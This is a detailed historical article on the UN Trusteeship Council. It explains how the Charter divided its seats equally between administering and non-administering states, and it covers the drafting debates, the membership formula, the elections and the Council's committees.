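# Equal Seats for Administering and Non-Administering States on the UN Trusteeship Council

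## The trusteeship system and the Council that supervised it

The Trusteeship Council is one of the six principal organs of the United Nations. Between 1947 and 1994 it supervised eleven trust territories in Africa and the Pacific, which foreign states governed under agreements with the UN. Its job was to examine how these states governed and to press them towards the UN Charter's goal of self-government or independence for the territories. Unusually, half of the Council's seats went to states that administered trust territories and half to states that administered none.

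### From mandates to trust territories

The trusteeship system grew out of an arrangement made after the First World War. The victors held colonies and provinces taken from Germany and the Ottoman Empire as "mandates" under the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, rather than annexing them. They reported every year to the League's Permanent Mandates Commission, a panel of experts who served as individuals, not as government delegates. Some mandates in the Middle East became independent states. Twelve mandates remained in 1945, according to the United Nations yearbook for 1946–47.

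The League did not transfer these twelve mandates to the UN when it dissolved. In its *Resolution on Mandates* (1946), the League's Assembly declared that its own functions would end and observed that the Charter contained similar principles. It also noted that the governing states intended to keep administering the territories under their existing obligations until they and the UN agreed on other arrangements. Every transfer therefore needed its own negotiation. Chapter XII of the United Nations Charter opened the new system to existing mandates, to territories detached from enemy states in the Second World War, and to any other colony whose ruler chose to bring it in. But Article 77 left the choice of territories and the terms of their entry to "subsequent agreement".

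No state ever voluntarily placed a colony under trusteeship. In 1947 India proposed that the General Assembly express the hope that some would, but the proposal failed, as the political scientist Harold K. Jacobson recounts in his encyclopedia article *Trusteeship*. Ten of the twelve mandates became trust territories. Palestine did not, and South Africa refused to place South-West Africa (now Namibia) under trusteeship despite a series of Assembly resolutions urging it to. The eleventh trust territory was Somaliland, a former Italian colony that Italy administered again from 1950, with a ten-year limit. Jacobson notes that this was the only trust territory for which the administering states accepted a final date for independence.

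The trusteeship system was small. A United Nations (1953) public information booklet put the population of the trust territories at twenty million, compared with some 150 million in the colonies that stayed outside the system. The General Assembly approved the first eight trusteeship agreements on 13 December 1946, and the other three followed by the end of 1950, according to the United Nations' *Operation of the Trusteeship System*, a chapter of the 1959 yearbook.

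| Trust territory | Administering state | Agreement in force | Population, about 1953 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanganyika | United Kingdom | 13 December 1946 | 7,946,000 |
| Ruanda-Urundi | Belgium | 13 December 1946 | 4,109,000 |
| French Cameroons | France | 13 December 1946 | 3,077,000 |
| British Cameroons | United Kingdom | 13 December 1946 | 1,400,000 |
| French Togoland | France | 13 December 1946 | 1,030,000 |
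| British Togoland | United Kingdom | 13 December 1946 | 410,000 |
| New Guinea | Australia | 13 December 1946 | 1,100,000 |
| Western Samoa | New Zealand | 13 December 1946 | 85,000 |
| Pacific Islands | United States | 18 July 1947 | 57,000 |
| Nauru | Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom | 1 November 1947 | 3,200 |
| Somaliland | Italy | 2 December 1950 | 1,242,000 |

Nauru was unusual because three states held the trusteeship jointly. Australia governed the territory on behalf of all three, and some UN lists name only Australia.

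### Who answered to whom

Each trusteeship began with an agreement. Article 81 of the Charter required the agreement to set out the terms of administration and name the "administering authority", which could be one state, several states or the UN itself. The UN never served as an administering authority. Delegates twice proposed direct UN administration, and both proposals failed, according to *Article 81*, a study in the Repertory of Practice, the UN Secretariat's published record of how the organization applied each Charter article.

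The states that already held the territories drafted the agreements, and Article 79 required a mandatory power's consent to any terms. The General Assembly could reject an agreement but not impose one. Its power of approval gave it some leverage, though how much depended on the state involved. Late in 1946 an Assembly sub-committee reviewed the first eight drafts. Several members objected to a phrase that allowed New Zealand to govern Western Samoa "as an integral part" of New Zealand, because they thought it could lead to annexation. The sub-committee voted 9 to 7 to delete the phrase, and New Zealand accepted the change. It also voted 8 to 5 to delete three words from the draft for New Guinea. Critics feared that the words would shut out the Trusteeship Council if Australia abused its power to combine the territory's administration with that of its neighbours. Australia refused the deletion,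 and the sponsor of the change dropped it.

Once an agreement was in force, supervision passed to the UN. Article 85 gave this function to the General Assembly, with the Trusteeship Council "operating under the authority of the General Assembly". The Council did the detailed work and reported every year. The Assembly's Fourth Committee, in which every UN member had a seat, then debated the report. The Assembly's authority over the Council mattered a good deal later, because the administering states held half the votes in the Council but were a small minority in the Assembly.

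The agreements also had to come first because no state could fill the administering half of the Council until it formally administered a trust territory. In its resolutions of December 1946, the UN General Assembly noted that the first eight agreements had designated Australia, Belgium, France, New Zealand and the United Kingdom as administering authorities, and that the conditions for setting up the Council "can thus be fulfilled". The Council opened its first session on 26 March 1947.

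### The exception in the Pacific

The Pacific Islands, comprising the Marshall, Mariana and Caroline groups, were the only trust territory designated a "strategic area". They had been a Japanese mandate until the United States captured them in the war. Article 82 of the Charter allowed an agreement to designate all or part of a territory as strategic, and Article 83 moved every UN function in such an area from the General Assembly to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Jacobson writes that the Charter's drafters inserted these provisions to accommodate American wishes.

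The Security Council approved the agreement for the islands in April 1947. The United Nations' *Article 83*, another study in the Repertory, describes the debate. The United States disliked two proposed amendments, but its representative said he would not vote against them. He thought it improper to use the veto when his government was both a permanent member of the Security Council and a party to the agreement. He added that his government could withdraw the whole draft if the amendments passed. The United States therefore gave up little by not using its veto. Both amendments failed.

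A second argument concerned how to divide work between the two Councils. Under Article 83 the Security Council "shall" use the Trusteeship Council's assistance on political, economic, social and educational matters in strategic areas. Most members of the Security Council's committee of experts read this as an obligation, unless security considerations or the trusteeship agreement prevented it. Two members thought it only permitted the Security Council to seek help, and wanted that Council to keep the work and decide case by case when to ask. The majority's reading prevailed in Security Council resolution 70 of 7 March 1949, which passed by 8 votes to none, with Egypt, the Soviet Union and Soviet Ukraine abstaining. The resolution asked the Trusteeship Council to apply its ordinary procedures to strategic areas and send its reports to the Security Council, which reserved security questions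 for itself.

After that, the Trusteeship Council examined the Pacific Islands each year much as it did the other trust territories. The one large exception was that the agreement let the United States decide how far UN supervision applied in any area it closed for security reasons. The United States closed Bikini and Eniwetok atolls to UN visitors and gave notice each time, as the agreement required. By the mid-1950s the Security Council had considered neither closure.

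### What the Council could do

Article 87 of the Charter allowed the Council to examine reports, accept petitions and send missions to the territories. Every year, each administering state answered a long questionnaire that the Council had drawn up. Anyone could petition, and hundreds did each year. The United Nations booklet mentions a schoolboy in Togoland who wanted trains to run through his village, and the leaders of Western Samoa, who wanted self-government. A visiting mission reached each territory about every third year, normally with two members from administering states and two from non-administering states. The administering state had some influence over each of these procedures. It wrote the annual report, the Council examined petitions "in consultation with" it, and missions travelled at times to which it had agreed. The booklet describes the UN's role as "to supervise, not to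 govern". The Council could only make recommendations, while the agreements gave the administering states full powers of legislation, administration and jurisdiction.

Before the Council made recommendations on a territory, the administering state sent a special representative, often its most senior official there, to make an opening statement and answer members' questions. After a general debate, a drafting committee wrote a report, and the Council voted on its conclusions and recommendations. These texts were the Council's main means of influence, since it had no power to give orders. A criticism that failed to win a majority could still appear in the report's summary of members' individual statements, but not as the Council's own view.

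### Half the seats for the supervised

Who cast those votes was a matter for Article 86, at the head of Chapter XIII of the United Nations Charter. It gave a seat to every UN member that administered a trust territory and to every permanent member of the Security Council that did not. The General Assembly then elected as many further members as it took to leave the total "equally divided" between members "which administer trust territories and those which do not". In January 1954, for instance, there were six on each side. (Italy, which had not yet joined the UN, took part without a vote.)

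Half of the Council's members were the states it supervised. The Charter guaranteed them that share however many of them there were, although ordinary ideas of oversight would suggest excluding such parties or at least keeping them in a minority. Nothing in Chapter XIII prevented Belgium from voting on a recommendation about its own rule in Ruanda-Urundi. The five other administering members would face the same questions about their own territories, so they had every reason to consider precedent when they voted.

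Jacobson, writing in the 1960s while the system was still operating, gives some support to the suspicion that the Council was weak. He argues that because the administering powers were much stronger in the Council than in the General Assembly, the Council viewed existing colonial practice more favorably and made more modest demands about the pace of change. Yet he also judges that trusteeship as a whole improved colonial regimes and hastened their end, and he credits much of its effectiveness to close contact with the inhabitants and the officials who governed them. These are a scholar's assessments, not measurements, and Jacobson himself complained that hardly anyone had tried to compare progress in the territories against an objective standard. Still, they suggest that the equal division was not simply a gift to the colonial powers, whose cooperation the UN needed for every report and visit.

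### The Council today

Palau, the last part of the Pacific Islands territory still under trusteeship, became independent in October 1994, and the Council suspended operations on 1 November, according to the United Nations' *Trusteeship Council* page. The Council had already dropped its duty to meet every year, and it now meets when its president or a majority of its members decides to, or when the General Assembly or the Security Council asks. Chapter XIII remains in the Charter, and only an amendment could remove it. The Council's members today are the five permanent members of the Security Council: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. None of them administers a trust territory, because there are none left.

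The Council's meetings are now almost a formality. On 12 December 2025, the members elected a French president and a British vice-president, both by acclamation, and left the date of the next meeting open, according to the United Nations' *Consejo de Administración Fiduciaria* (2025), an automatic transcript. The only other business was a letter that had arrived the previous afternoon from the Marshall Islands, once part of the strategic area. The chair proposed that the Council's presidency consult the Marshallese delegation about its request, then adjourned the meeting.

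The Marshall Islands still has a grievance against the trusteeship system. The United States carried out 67 nuclear tests there between 1946 and 1958. According to a UN summary of a 2025 speech to the General Assembly, the country's president called on the UN to acknowledge and apologize for what happened under its flag, and pointed to the Trusteeship Council's coming December meeting. President Hilda Heine was still asking for an apology in September 2026, according to the Pacific Islands News Association's *President Heine warns against seabed mining, calls for UN nuclear testing apology* (2026). Heine told the General Assembly that trusteeship had been meant to safeguard the well-being of the Marshallese people.

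## Why the drafters of the Charter chose equal numbers

Governments had no seats on the body that supervised the League's mandates. The drafters of the UN Charter gave them seats on the Trusteeship Council in 1945, so they had to decide how many would go to the administering states, whose work the Council would supervise.

### The League's commission of experts

The Permanent Mandates Commission began with nine members, five of them from countries without mandates. Its rules required that a majority come from such countries. The League added a German member in 1927. The League Council, the organization's executive body, chose the members for personal merit and competence, and none could hold a post that made them directly dependent on their government. The Council approved these rules on 1 December 1920, according to a list of League documents in the records of the International Court of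 Justice (1949). When the commission examined a mandate, the governing state sent an official to answer questions, but the official had no vote.

Huntington Gilchrist (1945) explains in *Colonial Questions at the San Francisco Conference* that the League's mandates commission decided by simple majority. Gilchrist had been assistant director of the League's mandates section and was an official at the conference that wrote the Charter. Experts from states that held no mandates had a slight majority on the commission, but it could only advise. The League's Council and Assembly made the decisions, and they had to be unanimous. Any League member could sit on the Council while it discussed matters that specially affected that member's interests, so a mandatory power had something close to a veto over decisions about the territory it governed.

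The Charter changed both parts of this arrangement. The members of the Trusteeship Council were states, and their delegates spoke for governments. The Charter kept a trace of the older idea by requiring each member to appoint a "specially qualified" person. This requirement puzzled the Soviet delegate S. A. Golunsky when a drafting committee reviewed the text on 20 June 1945. He pointed out that the members of other UN bodies were states, whereas these seemed to be persons and experts. According to minutes the United Nations later published, K. H. Bailey of Australia replied that this case was different because the drafters hoped governments would choose experts.

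The unanimity rule disappeared too. The Trusteeship Council would decide by simple majority and the General Assembly by two-thirds on important questions, so no governing state could block a decision alone in either body. Half the seats in the Council gave these states a collective substitute for the individual veto they had lost. Gilchrist describes both sets of rules but does not draw this inference from them.

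### Six proposals

The great powers' 1944 draft plan for the United Nations, written at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington, left out colonial questions. At Yalta in February 1945, Churchill, Roosevelt and Stalin agreed which categories of territory could come under trusteeship. They also agreed that the San Francisco conference would settle only the principles and machinery of trusteeship and would not discuss particular territories.

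Delegates therefore had to design a council without knowing which states would administer trust territories, or how many. At a meeting of the five great powers on 30 April, the French repeatedly said that it was hard to discuss machinery without knowing which territories it was for, according to the American *Memorandum of Meeting on Trusteeship* (1945). A council with a fixed number of elected seats might have given either side a large majority. A ratio would work however many administering states there were.

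The conference had six full proposals by the deadline of 11 May. The United States draft, published on 5 May, gave a seat to every state that administered a trust territory and had the General Assembly name an equal number of other states for three-year periods. Leo Pasvolsky, the State Department official who took the American delegation through the draft on 26 April, focused on the administering states. He said the idea was that they "would be permanently on the Council", according to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Nineteenth Meeting of the United States Delegation (A)* (1945).

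France, also on 5 May, and China, on 10 May, suggested the same basic arrangement. In all three drafts, the administering states had seats by right, and the Assembly was free to choose all the members of the other half.

The United Kingdom published its proposals on 6 May. Gilchrist counts them among those that followed the American pattern. Like the American draft, they let each colonial power decide whether to place its territories under trusteeship. But they also included a declaration of principles for all dependent territories, whether or not they were under trusteeship. After many changes, this declaration became Chapter XI of the Charter.

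Although Australia held mandates itself, its proposals, published on 5 May, called for stricter UN supervision and would have allowed colonies to be placed under trusteeship without the colonial power's consent. The conference kept the system voluntary. If trusteeship had been compulsory, the UN would not have needed to persuade the governing states to take part, and one of the main arguments for giving them generous representation would have disappeared.

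The Soviet Union presented its paper last, on 11 May, as amendments to the American draft. On membership, it wanted the five permanent members of the Security Council to have permanent seats on the Trusteeship Council.

Four days later Harold Stassen, the American delegate in charge of trusteeship, gave the conference's trusteeship committee a single working paper. His delegation had drafted it after consulting others, chiefly those of the other four great powers. The committee debated and amended it from 17 May to 18 June.

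### The Soviet objection and the clause that met it

Under the American formula, a great power could join the Council either by administering a trust territory or by winning an election in the General Assembly. Britain and France held mandates, and the United States held Japan's former islands in the Pacific. China and the Soviet Union had no such territories, so they would have depended on the votes of other states every three years.

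The Soviet objection is usually attributed to this risk. *The Composition of the Trusteeship Council* (1969), an article in an American law journal, says the objection was "apparently motivated" by fear of exclusion. It relies on a 1949 commentary by the legal scholars Leland Goodrich and Edvard Hambro, who noted that the American, French and Chinese arrangement could have left one or more permanent members without a seat. The formula clearly carried that risk, but later writers inferred the Soviet motive.

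American papers from the conference support the inference. The U.S. State Department's *Index* to them lists several separate discussions of the Soviet "expectation of representation" on the Council. After the meeting of 30 April, Abe Fortas of the U.S. Interior Department had the distinct impression that the Soviet Union would insist on being a party to every trusteeship arrangement in the Pacific.

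The drafters met the objection by adding a clause that gives seats by right to the permanent members that did not administer territories. Suppose that six states administer territories and three of them are permanent members. Under the American draft, the Assembly would have elected six other states. Under the new clause, the other two permanent members are seated automatically and the Assembly elects only four. The administering states still hold half the seats, but the Assembly fills fewer of the rest.

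In 1945 it was not certain whether the Soviet Union would join the administering or the non-administering states. The American index also lists the Soviet Union as a "potential administering authority", and the peace treaties had yet to settle what would happen to Italy's colonies. The new clause gave the Soviet Union a seat in either case.

### Egypt's amendment and "world-wide interests"

In June, Egypt proposed an amendment to the paragraph on membership, and the debate centered on the great powers' claim to special treatment. Ruth Russell and Jeannette Muther describe the exchange in their 1958 history of the Charter, which *The Composition of the Trusteeship Council* quotes. They write that the great powers implied in their reply that wisdom goes with power, and that no delegate openly challenged the idea. The committee, "evidently accepting the ultimatum", then rejected the amendment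 and adopted the paragraph as the United States had submitted it.

The word "ultimatum" and the equation of wisdom with power are the historians' own, but their account fits what Gilchrist saw of the committee at work. He writes that the five powers became "an effective directing group" there because they consulted one another throughout, a role they failed to keep in some other committees. Egypt, Iraq, Syria and the Philippines were among the most active of the smaller states. All four had a recent colonial past, and none could expect a guaranteed seat.

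The minutes of the drafting committee's meeting on 20 June give a fuller justification for the great powers' seats. Norman Robertson of Canada suggested adding the word "permanent" to the clause on the five powers. A speaker whom the minutes do not name answered that the trusteeship committee had debated the point at some length. The speaker said the five would sit on the Trusteeship Council "because of their world-wide interests", not because they belonged to the Security Council. *The Composition of the Trusteeship Council* wrongly credits the phrase about world-wide interests to the Canadian delegate.

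Robertson then proposed a "such ... as" construction, and the Charter uses one. Article 86 gives seats to "such of those Members mentioned by name in Article 23" as do not administer trust territories. Article 23 lists the five permanent members of the Security Council, so the drafters identified these states by their permanent membership, although according to the speaker that was not the reason for seating them.

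Worldwide interests might be a reason to give China or the Soviet Union a seat, but not to divide the Council evenly, since a great power could sit just as easily on a council with a majority of non-administering states.

### Three reasons for equality

The people closest to the drafting said little about why administering and non-administering states should have equal numbers of seats. Pasvolsky gave the American delegation no reason when he went through the draft on 26 April. Gilchrist, writing a few months after the conference, described the rule without explaining its purpose. The explicit explanations came later, from diplomats and scholars who already knew how the Council had worked.

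One explanation is that equal numbers kept the administering states from controlling their own supervision. A Soviet delegate told the Trusteeship Council in November 1967 that the rule "was intended to prevent the first group of Powers from outnumbering the second", the first group being the administering states. Article 86 lends this some support. Every administering state sits by right, so each new one adds a vote to that side, and without a balancing rule these states could have become a majority by signing trusteeship agreements.

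The delegate had an interest in this reading, however. By 1967 the non-administering members outnumbered the administering ones, and he was arguing against any amendment to restore the balance; eight years earlier a Soviet delegate had said that an unequal Council would violate the Charter. Fear of control by the administering states also explains only why they received no more than half the seats, not why they received as many as half. If the drafters had simply wanted to prevent that control, the League's commission offered a stronger model, with a majority from countries that held no mandates.

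The drafters also chose equal numbers to protect the administering states from a hostile majority. Under simple majority voting, a group with half the votes can block any resolution if it votes together, but it cannot pass one alone. *The Composition of the Trusteeship Council* quotes a 1959 passage in which Sydney Bailey noted that neither side could force through a resolution the other found unacceptable, which he thought encouraged moderation.

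Gilchrist reports that in 1945 some colonial powers regarded the United States as the centre of anti-colonial feeling and even suspected it of wanting to force changes on them. The delegates of one colonial power objected to the words "they undertake" in the declaration on dependent territories, because their government could never join in a common pledge, and the committee changed the wording. A government that objected to a common pledge would probably not have welcomed a supervisory council in which critics could outvote it every year.

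Equal numbers gave the administering states only partial protection, because the Council answered to the General Assembly, where no rule kept the two groups equal. Drafters determined to shield those states completely would not have put the Assembly above the Council. The arrangement makes sense as a bargain between two groups that distrusted each other. The administering states could block criticism in the Council, which did the detailed work, and their critics could still appeal to the larger Assembly.

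The remaining argument is practical. The governing states might have kept their territories out of the system if they had not been given a strong position on the Council. They were free to do so, since every transfer needed their agreement. At the American delegation's meeting on 26 April, Senator Arthur Vandenberg asked whether anything in the draft would stop the United States from taking an imaginary "island X" that American forces held and the military considered vital. Admiral Russell Willson answered that nothing would. Artemus Gates, the assistant secretary of the navy for air, had already warned the delegation not to assume that the mandated territories would go into trusteeship. With that much freedom, the governing states could bargain for favorable terms of supervision, such as half the seats on the Council.

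But the same minutes suggest that equal numbers did little to reassure the Americans about their own islands, and that their veto in the Security Council mattered more to them. Willson stressed the veto and said it was why the draft placed strategic areas under the Security Council. Nobody at the meeting mentioned the division of seats on the Trusteeship Council as a safeguard.

Other governments' decisions are mixed evidence. South Africa would have gained a seat by right if it had placed South-West Africa under trusteeship, but it made clear at San Francisco that it intended to incorporate the territory instead. The prospect of a seat did not persuade any state to volunteer a colony either, and in October 1945 Gilchrist already thought it likely that none would. Five other mandatory powers did bring in their African and Pacific mandates, but they might have accepted fewer seats, since all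 five had worked for two decades under a League commission on which nationals of the mandatory powers were in the minority. In those years, however, the unanimity rule had protected them in the League Council.

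## How Article 86 filled the seats

Article 86 based the Trusteeship Council's size on the number of administering members. The Council therefore had "no fixed total" of members, as the UN Secretariat explained to the General Assembly in September 1946 in a memorandum titled *Conditions Necessary for the Constitution of the Trusteeship Council*. According to the memorandum, the Council could come into being without an election. The Assembly had to elect members only if the numbers of administering and non-administering members would otherwise be unequal.

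### The formula

Article 86 gave a seat to each UN member that administered a trust territory and to each permanent member of the Security Council that administered none. The General Assembly had to elect enough other states to make the numbers of administering and non-administering members equal, so the Council was to have twice as many members as there were administering states. An administering state had one seat however many territories it governed. This included the United Kingdom, which governed three trust territories alone and shared responsibility for Nauru.

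If only Britain, France and Belgium had brought territories into the system, there would have been three administering states and three permanent members that administered no trust territories: China, the Soviet Union and the United States. The two groups would have been equal without any elected members, so the Council would have had six members.

Each new administering member makes the Council larger by two, but the number of states the General Assembly has to elect depends on which state it is. If a state from outside the Council takes on a trust territory, the administering side gains one member, and the Assembly elects one more state to balance it. If a permanent member of the Security Council does so, it moves from the non-administering side to the administering side, so the Assembly has to elect two more states.

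The formula works only if A is at least as large as P. If A is smaller, E becomes negative, and the Council could reach equality only by removing permanent members whose seats the Charter guarantees. *The Composition of the Trusteeship Council* quotes the international lawyer Derek Bowett, who pointed out this defect in 1963. It also cites a calculation from James Murray's 1957 book on the trusteeship system, which found that there had to be at least three administering states, and that three were enough only if two of them were permanent members.

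Murray's result follows from the formula. Let B be the number of permanent members that administer trust territories. Then P = 5 − B, and E = A + B − 5. A permanent member that administers a territory counts twice, once in A and once in B. With three administering states, B must be at least two, or E is negative. With only two administering states, A + B cannot exceed four, so E is negative and the formula fails whichever states they are.

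### Ten, twelve and fourteen members

The Council had three sizes between 1947 and 1959.

| Period | Administering members (A) | Permanent members administering nothing (P) | Elected members (E) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1947 | 5: Australia, Belgium, France, New Zealand, United Kingdom | 3: China, Soviet Union, United States | 2: Iraq, Mexico | 10 |
| From November 1947 | 6: the same five and the United States | 2: China, Soviet Union | 4: at first Costa Rica, Iraq, Mexico, Philippines | 12 |
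| 1956 to 1959 | 7: the same six and Italy | 2: China, Soviet Union | 5: Burma, Guatemala (later Paraguay), Haiti, India, Syria (later the United Arab Republic) | 14 |

A contemporary account in Papers Past, the National Library of New Zealand's digital archive, lists the ten original members. The United States began on the non-administering side, and an American, Francis Sayre, presided over the first session. The two sides were unequal at that session because the Soviet Union stayed away. A United Nations (1947) record of the meeting on 18 April shows nine members present.

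The United States became an administering member in July 1947, when its agreement for the Pacific Islands came into force. The Council then had six administering members and four non-administering members. On 1 October the Assembly's president, Oswaldo Aranha of Brazil, told delegates that they had to elect two more members "to restore the balance", according to the United Nations' *Ninety-fifth Plenary Meeting* (1947).

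American officials had foreseen this. In a December 1946 *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation*, the State Department official Green (1946) recorded asking Benjamin Gerig, a colleague at the Assembly, whether anyone had considered electing the two extra states in advance. Gerig answered that nothing had been done and that it was now too late to raise the idea.

The Assembly did not fill both seats until 13 November 1947, so the Council was unbalanced for almost four months. The imbalance probably affected no decision. The Council's second session opened on 20 November with the two new members taking part, according to a summary of United Nations activity. *The Composition of the Trusteeship Council* quotes the legal scholar Theodor Meron, who reviewed practice up to 1960 and found that the UN had never treated a temporary lack of parity as making the Council illegal.

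The Council kept twelve members for the next eight years, though the elected states changed. In February 1951 they were Argentina, the Dominican Republic, Iraq and Thailand, according to the United Nations' *Eighth Session, 319th Meeting* (1951).

The next increase came when Italy joined the UN. Italy had governed Somaliland since 1950, but Article 86 gave seats only to UN members, and Italy did not become one until 14 December 1955, according to the UN membership roster for that year. The number of administering members then rose from six to seven, while the number of permanent Security Council members that administered no trust territory stayed at two, so the Assembly had to fill five elected seats instead of four. A UN meeting record from 1956 lists all fourteen states, including Italy.

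*Article 86*, a study in the United Nations' Repertory of Practice, records the changes in membership that followed. On 7 March 1958 the United Arab Republic, the new union of Egypt and Syria, took over Syria's seat. Paraguay replaced Guatemala when Guatemala's term ended on 31 December 1958. Neither change affected the number of administering or non-administering states on the Council.

The formula determined which states had seats, but not which government represented each state. In the late 1950s the Republic of China, whose government had retreated to Taiwan, held the Chinese seat. At six consecutive regular sessions the Soviet delegate asked for a separate vote on the Chinese representative's credentials. The Council refused by 10 votes to 4 at the first five sessions and by 9 to 4, with one abstention, at the sixth. Only seven members were administering states, so at least two non-administering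 members must have opposed the Soviet request each time, which means the non-administering members did not vote as a bloc.

### Winning an elected seat

A candidate for an elected seat needed two-thirds of the votes in a secret ballot of the General Assembly. Elected members served three-year terms and could stand for re-election. In October 1947 Aranha told the Assembly that every UN member was eligible except the ten already on the Council.

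An elected member could not administer a *trust* territory, but it did not have to be a critic of colonial rule. The Netherlands, a colonial power, was eligible in 1947, and the United States had just spent several months on the non-administering side while governing Puerto Rico and Guam. The administering states helped to choose the other half of the Council by voting in these elections, but they were too few in the Assembly to control the result.

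In the first election, on 14 December 1946, Mexico received 36 votes and Iraq 34. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), reported these figures in a cablegram home and said it had voted for Uruguay and the Philippines, as instructed. The Soviet Union, Byelorussia, Ukraine and Yugoslavia announced before the vote that they would take no part, because they considered the trusteeship agreements contrary to the Charter.

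Green's memorandum shows some of the bargaining behind Mexico's seat. The American delegation had planned to support Iraq and Brazil, but then learned that Mexico was campaigning hard and claimed sixteen Latin American and six Arab votes. Senator Warren Austin felt too committed to Brazil to abandon it, so the delegation considered voting for Brazil on the first ballot, without campaigning for it, and switching to Mexico on the second if Mexico was ahead.

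The Americans also considered how the two candidates had behaved, including how often they had agreed with the United States, which was about to become an administering member under the Council's supervision. John Foster Dulles, a member of the delegation, had reportedly been dissatisfied with Mexico's approach to trusteeship, but Gerig now said that the Mexicans had been very helpful in the Fourth Committee, while the Brazilians "had contributed absolutely nothing". Only Mexico and Uruguay had supported the American position on monopolies in the territories.

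The 1947 election took ten ballots. On the first, the Philippines led with 27 votes, followed by Norway with 23, Costa Rica with 20 and Siam (now Thailand) with 15. The Assembly then limited the voting to these four. By the fourth ballot the Philippines had 36 votes, two short of the required 38, and the Assembly postponed the election. More voting on 20 October filled no seats. On 13 November the Philippines won with 41 votes on the eighth ballot. Costa Rica led Norway by 33 to 24 on the ninth, still short of two-thirds, and Norway withdrew to save the Assembly's time, according to the account in Papers Past. Costa Rica won the last seat with 46 votes.

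Later elections could be much quicker. On 19 December 1956, India and Haiti won second terms on a single ballot, with 57 and 54 votes respectively and 50 required, according to the United Nations' *627th Plenary Meeting* (1956). The Assembly also re-elected Burma and the United Arab Republic in October 1958. Re-election gave some elected members six years of experience, but the administering members, who never had to stand for election, could still expect to stay longer.

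All the elected members on these rosters came from Latin America, Asia or the Middle East. The two original seats went to one Latin American and one Arab state. In both 1947 and 1951, when there were four elected seats, Latin American states held two and Asian or Arab states held the other two. The fifth seat gave Asia and the Middle East a majority of the elected seats. Several of these states had themselves been under foreign rule, including Iraq and Syria, which had been League mandates.

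Seven of the eleven trust territories were in Africa, yet none of these rosters lists a state from south of the Sahara as an elected member. The region had few independent states. One of them, Liberia, received 36 votes in the 1956 election, 14 fewer than it needed.

Article 86 reserved no seats for particular regions, but governments still bargained over seats by region. In October 1955 the Assembly was deadlocked between the Philippines and Yugoslavia over a Security Council seat, and the United States proposed moving on to the elections for other bodies. The Soviet delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, objected that the Security Council result would largely determine decisions on Trusteeship Council candidates, especially those put forward on behalf of geographical areas, according to the United Nations' *535th Plenary Meeting* (1955). Norway's delegate agreed that the elections were connected.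 A state's chance of a Trusteeship Council seat could therefore depend on an election unrelated to trust territories.

### Equal numbers on committees and missions

Article 86 applied only to the Council, but the Council followed the same principle in the smaller bodies it created. From 1956 to 1959, all of them had equal numbers of members from administering and non-administering states, according to the United Nations study of the article. The visiting missions normally did too.

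The Council applied the same balance to the bodies that handled petitions. Under its rules, the Standing Committee on Petitions had three administering and three non-administering members. In 1960 the administering members were Belgium, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the non-administering members were China, India and the Soviet Union, according to the United Nations' *Article 87*. As petitions piled up, the Council had also created a two-member committee to sort incoming communications. Australia and the United Arab Republic served on it in 1960, and it examined 1,751 communications over three sessions. The drafting committees were also evenly split, and when the Council cut them from four members to two in 1962, it took one from each side.

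These committees did the preliminary work, so neither side had a majority even before a text reached the full Council.

The Standing Committee on Administrative Unions, a four-member body created in 1950, became the subject of a dispute. It monitored arrangements that joined the administration of a trust territory to that of a neighbouring colony. Tanganyika, for instance, shared a legislative assembly with Britain's other East African territories. Such unions could make it hard to see what was happening in the trust territory, or could gradually erase its separate status. According to a summary of United Nations activity in 1950, the committee's tasks included checking whether the administering states still supplied separate financial data for each territory, and whether they spent at least as much on a territory as they raised there.

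The committee first met on 18 August 1950. New Zealand and the United States represented the administering states, and Argentina and the Philippines represented the non-administering states. The Philippines' term on the Council then ended, and by February 1951 the Council had to decide whether the Philippines could stay on the committee.

Pierre Ryckmans of Belgium proposed that Thailand replace the Philippines. He also wanted a general rule that a state leaving the Council would automatically lose its committee seats. Britain, Australia, France and China took a similar view. Several delegates doubted that a state could do useful committee work if it no longer took part in the Council's examination of annual reports. The Australian delegate added that, if the exception became a habit, the committee's non-administering states might one day include no Council members.

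The opposition came from elected members. Argentina's delegate, who chaired the committee, would accept Thailand but not Belgium's general principle. He wanted UN members outside the Council to have every opportunity to take part in its work, and suggested keeping the Philippines for a fixed period. Iraq thought the committee could keep drawing on the Philippines' long experience without setting a precedent. The Dominican Republic pointed out that the rules of procedure did not limit committees to Council members. Ryckmans conceded this, but still thought it more logical to choose committee members from within the Council.

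The Council adopted an Argentine compromise under which the president would propose a new membership for a committee at the next regular session whenever a change in the Council's membership affected it. Ryckmans remarked that presidents had already been doing this. The decision gave the Council a way to replace departed states on committees without declaring that such states must always leave them.

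The problem affected only the elected states on the committee, so the two sides had equal numbers of seats but unequal experience. New Zealand and the United States had Council seats for as long as they governed trust territories, so they could keep their committee places indefinitely. The elected states had to leave the Council unless they won another term, and they took their knowledge with them. Thailand's delegate, Prince Wan Waithayakon, said that his delegation, as a new member, lacked experience of the Council's work and would abstain.

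### Speaking without a vote

Other states could take part in the Council's discussions without affecting its balance, because they had no vote. Under the UN's *Rules of Procedure of the Trusteeship Council* (1952), a member state outside the Council could join the discussion of any item it had placed on the agenda. UN specialized agencies could attend and speak on similar terms.

Italy needed its own arrangement because it governed a trust territory from 1950 but had no vote on the Council until it joined the UN. During that time, only six of the seven administering states could vote. In February 1951, over parts of three meetings, the Council adopted the United Nations' *Supplementary rules of procedure relating to the participation in the session* (1951), which covered Italy and the states that advised it in Somaliland.

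These rules allowed Italy to take part in any discussion of Somaliland or of the trusteeship system in general. But that June Gross (1951), the acting American representative at the UN, reported in a *Telegram* to the State Department that the Italian representative expected to speak only rarely and might not attend every session.

The advising states were Colombia, Egypt and the Philippines, which made up the UN Advisory Council for Somaliland. Under the trusteeship agreement, they could join the Trusteeship Council's discussions of the territory but not vote. They also took part when the Standing Committee on Petitions examined petitions from Somaliland. In 1958 Egypt became part of the United Arab Republic, which had a full seat on the Trusteeship Council.

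The people of the trust territories had no seat, voting or non-voting. Article 86 balanced two groups of states, and trust territories such as Tanganyika and Western Samoa belonged to neither. Non-administering members might speak up for the inhabitants, but the inhabitants could not choose, instruct or replace them.

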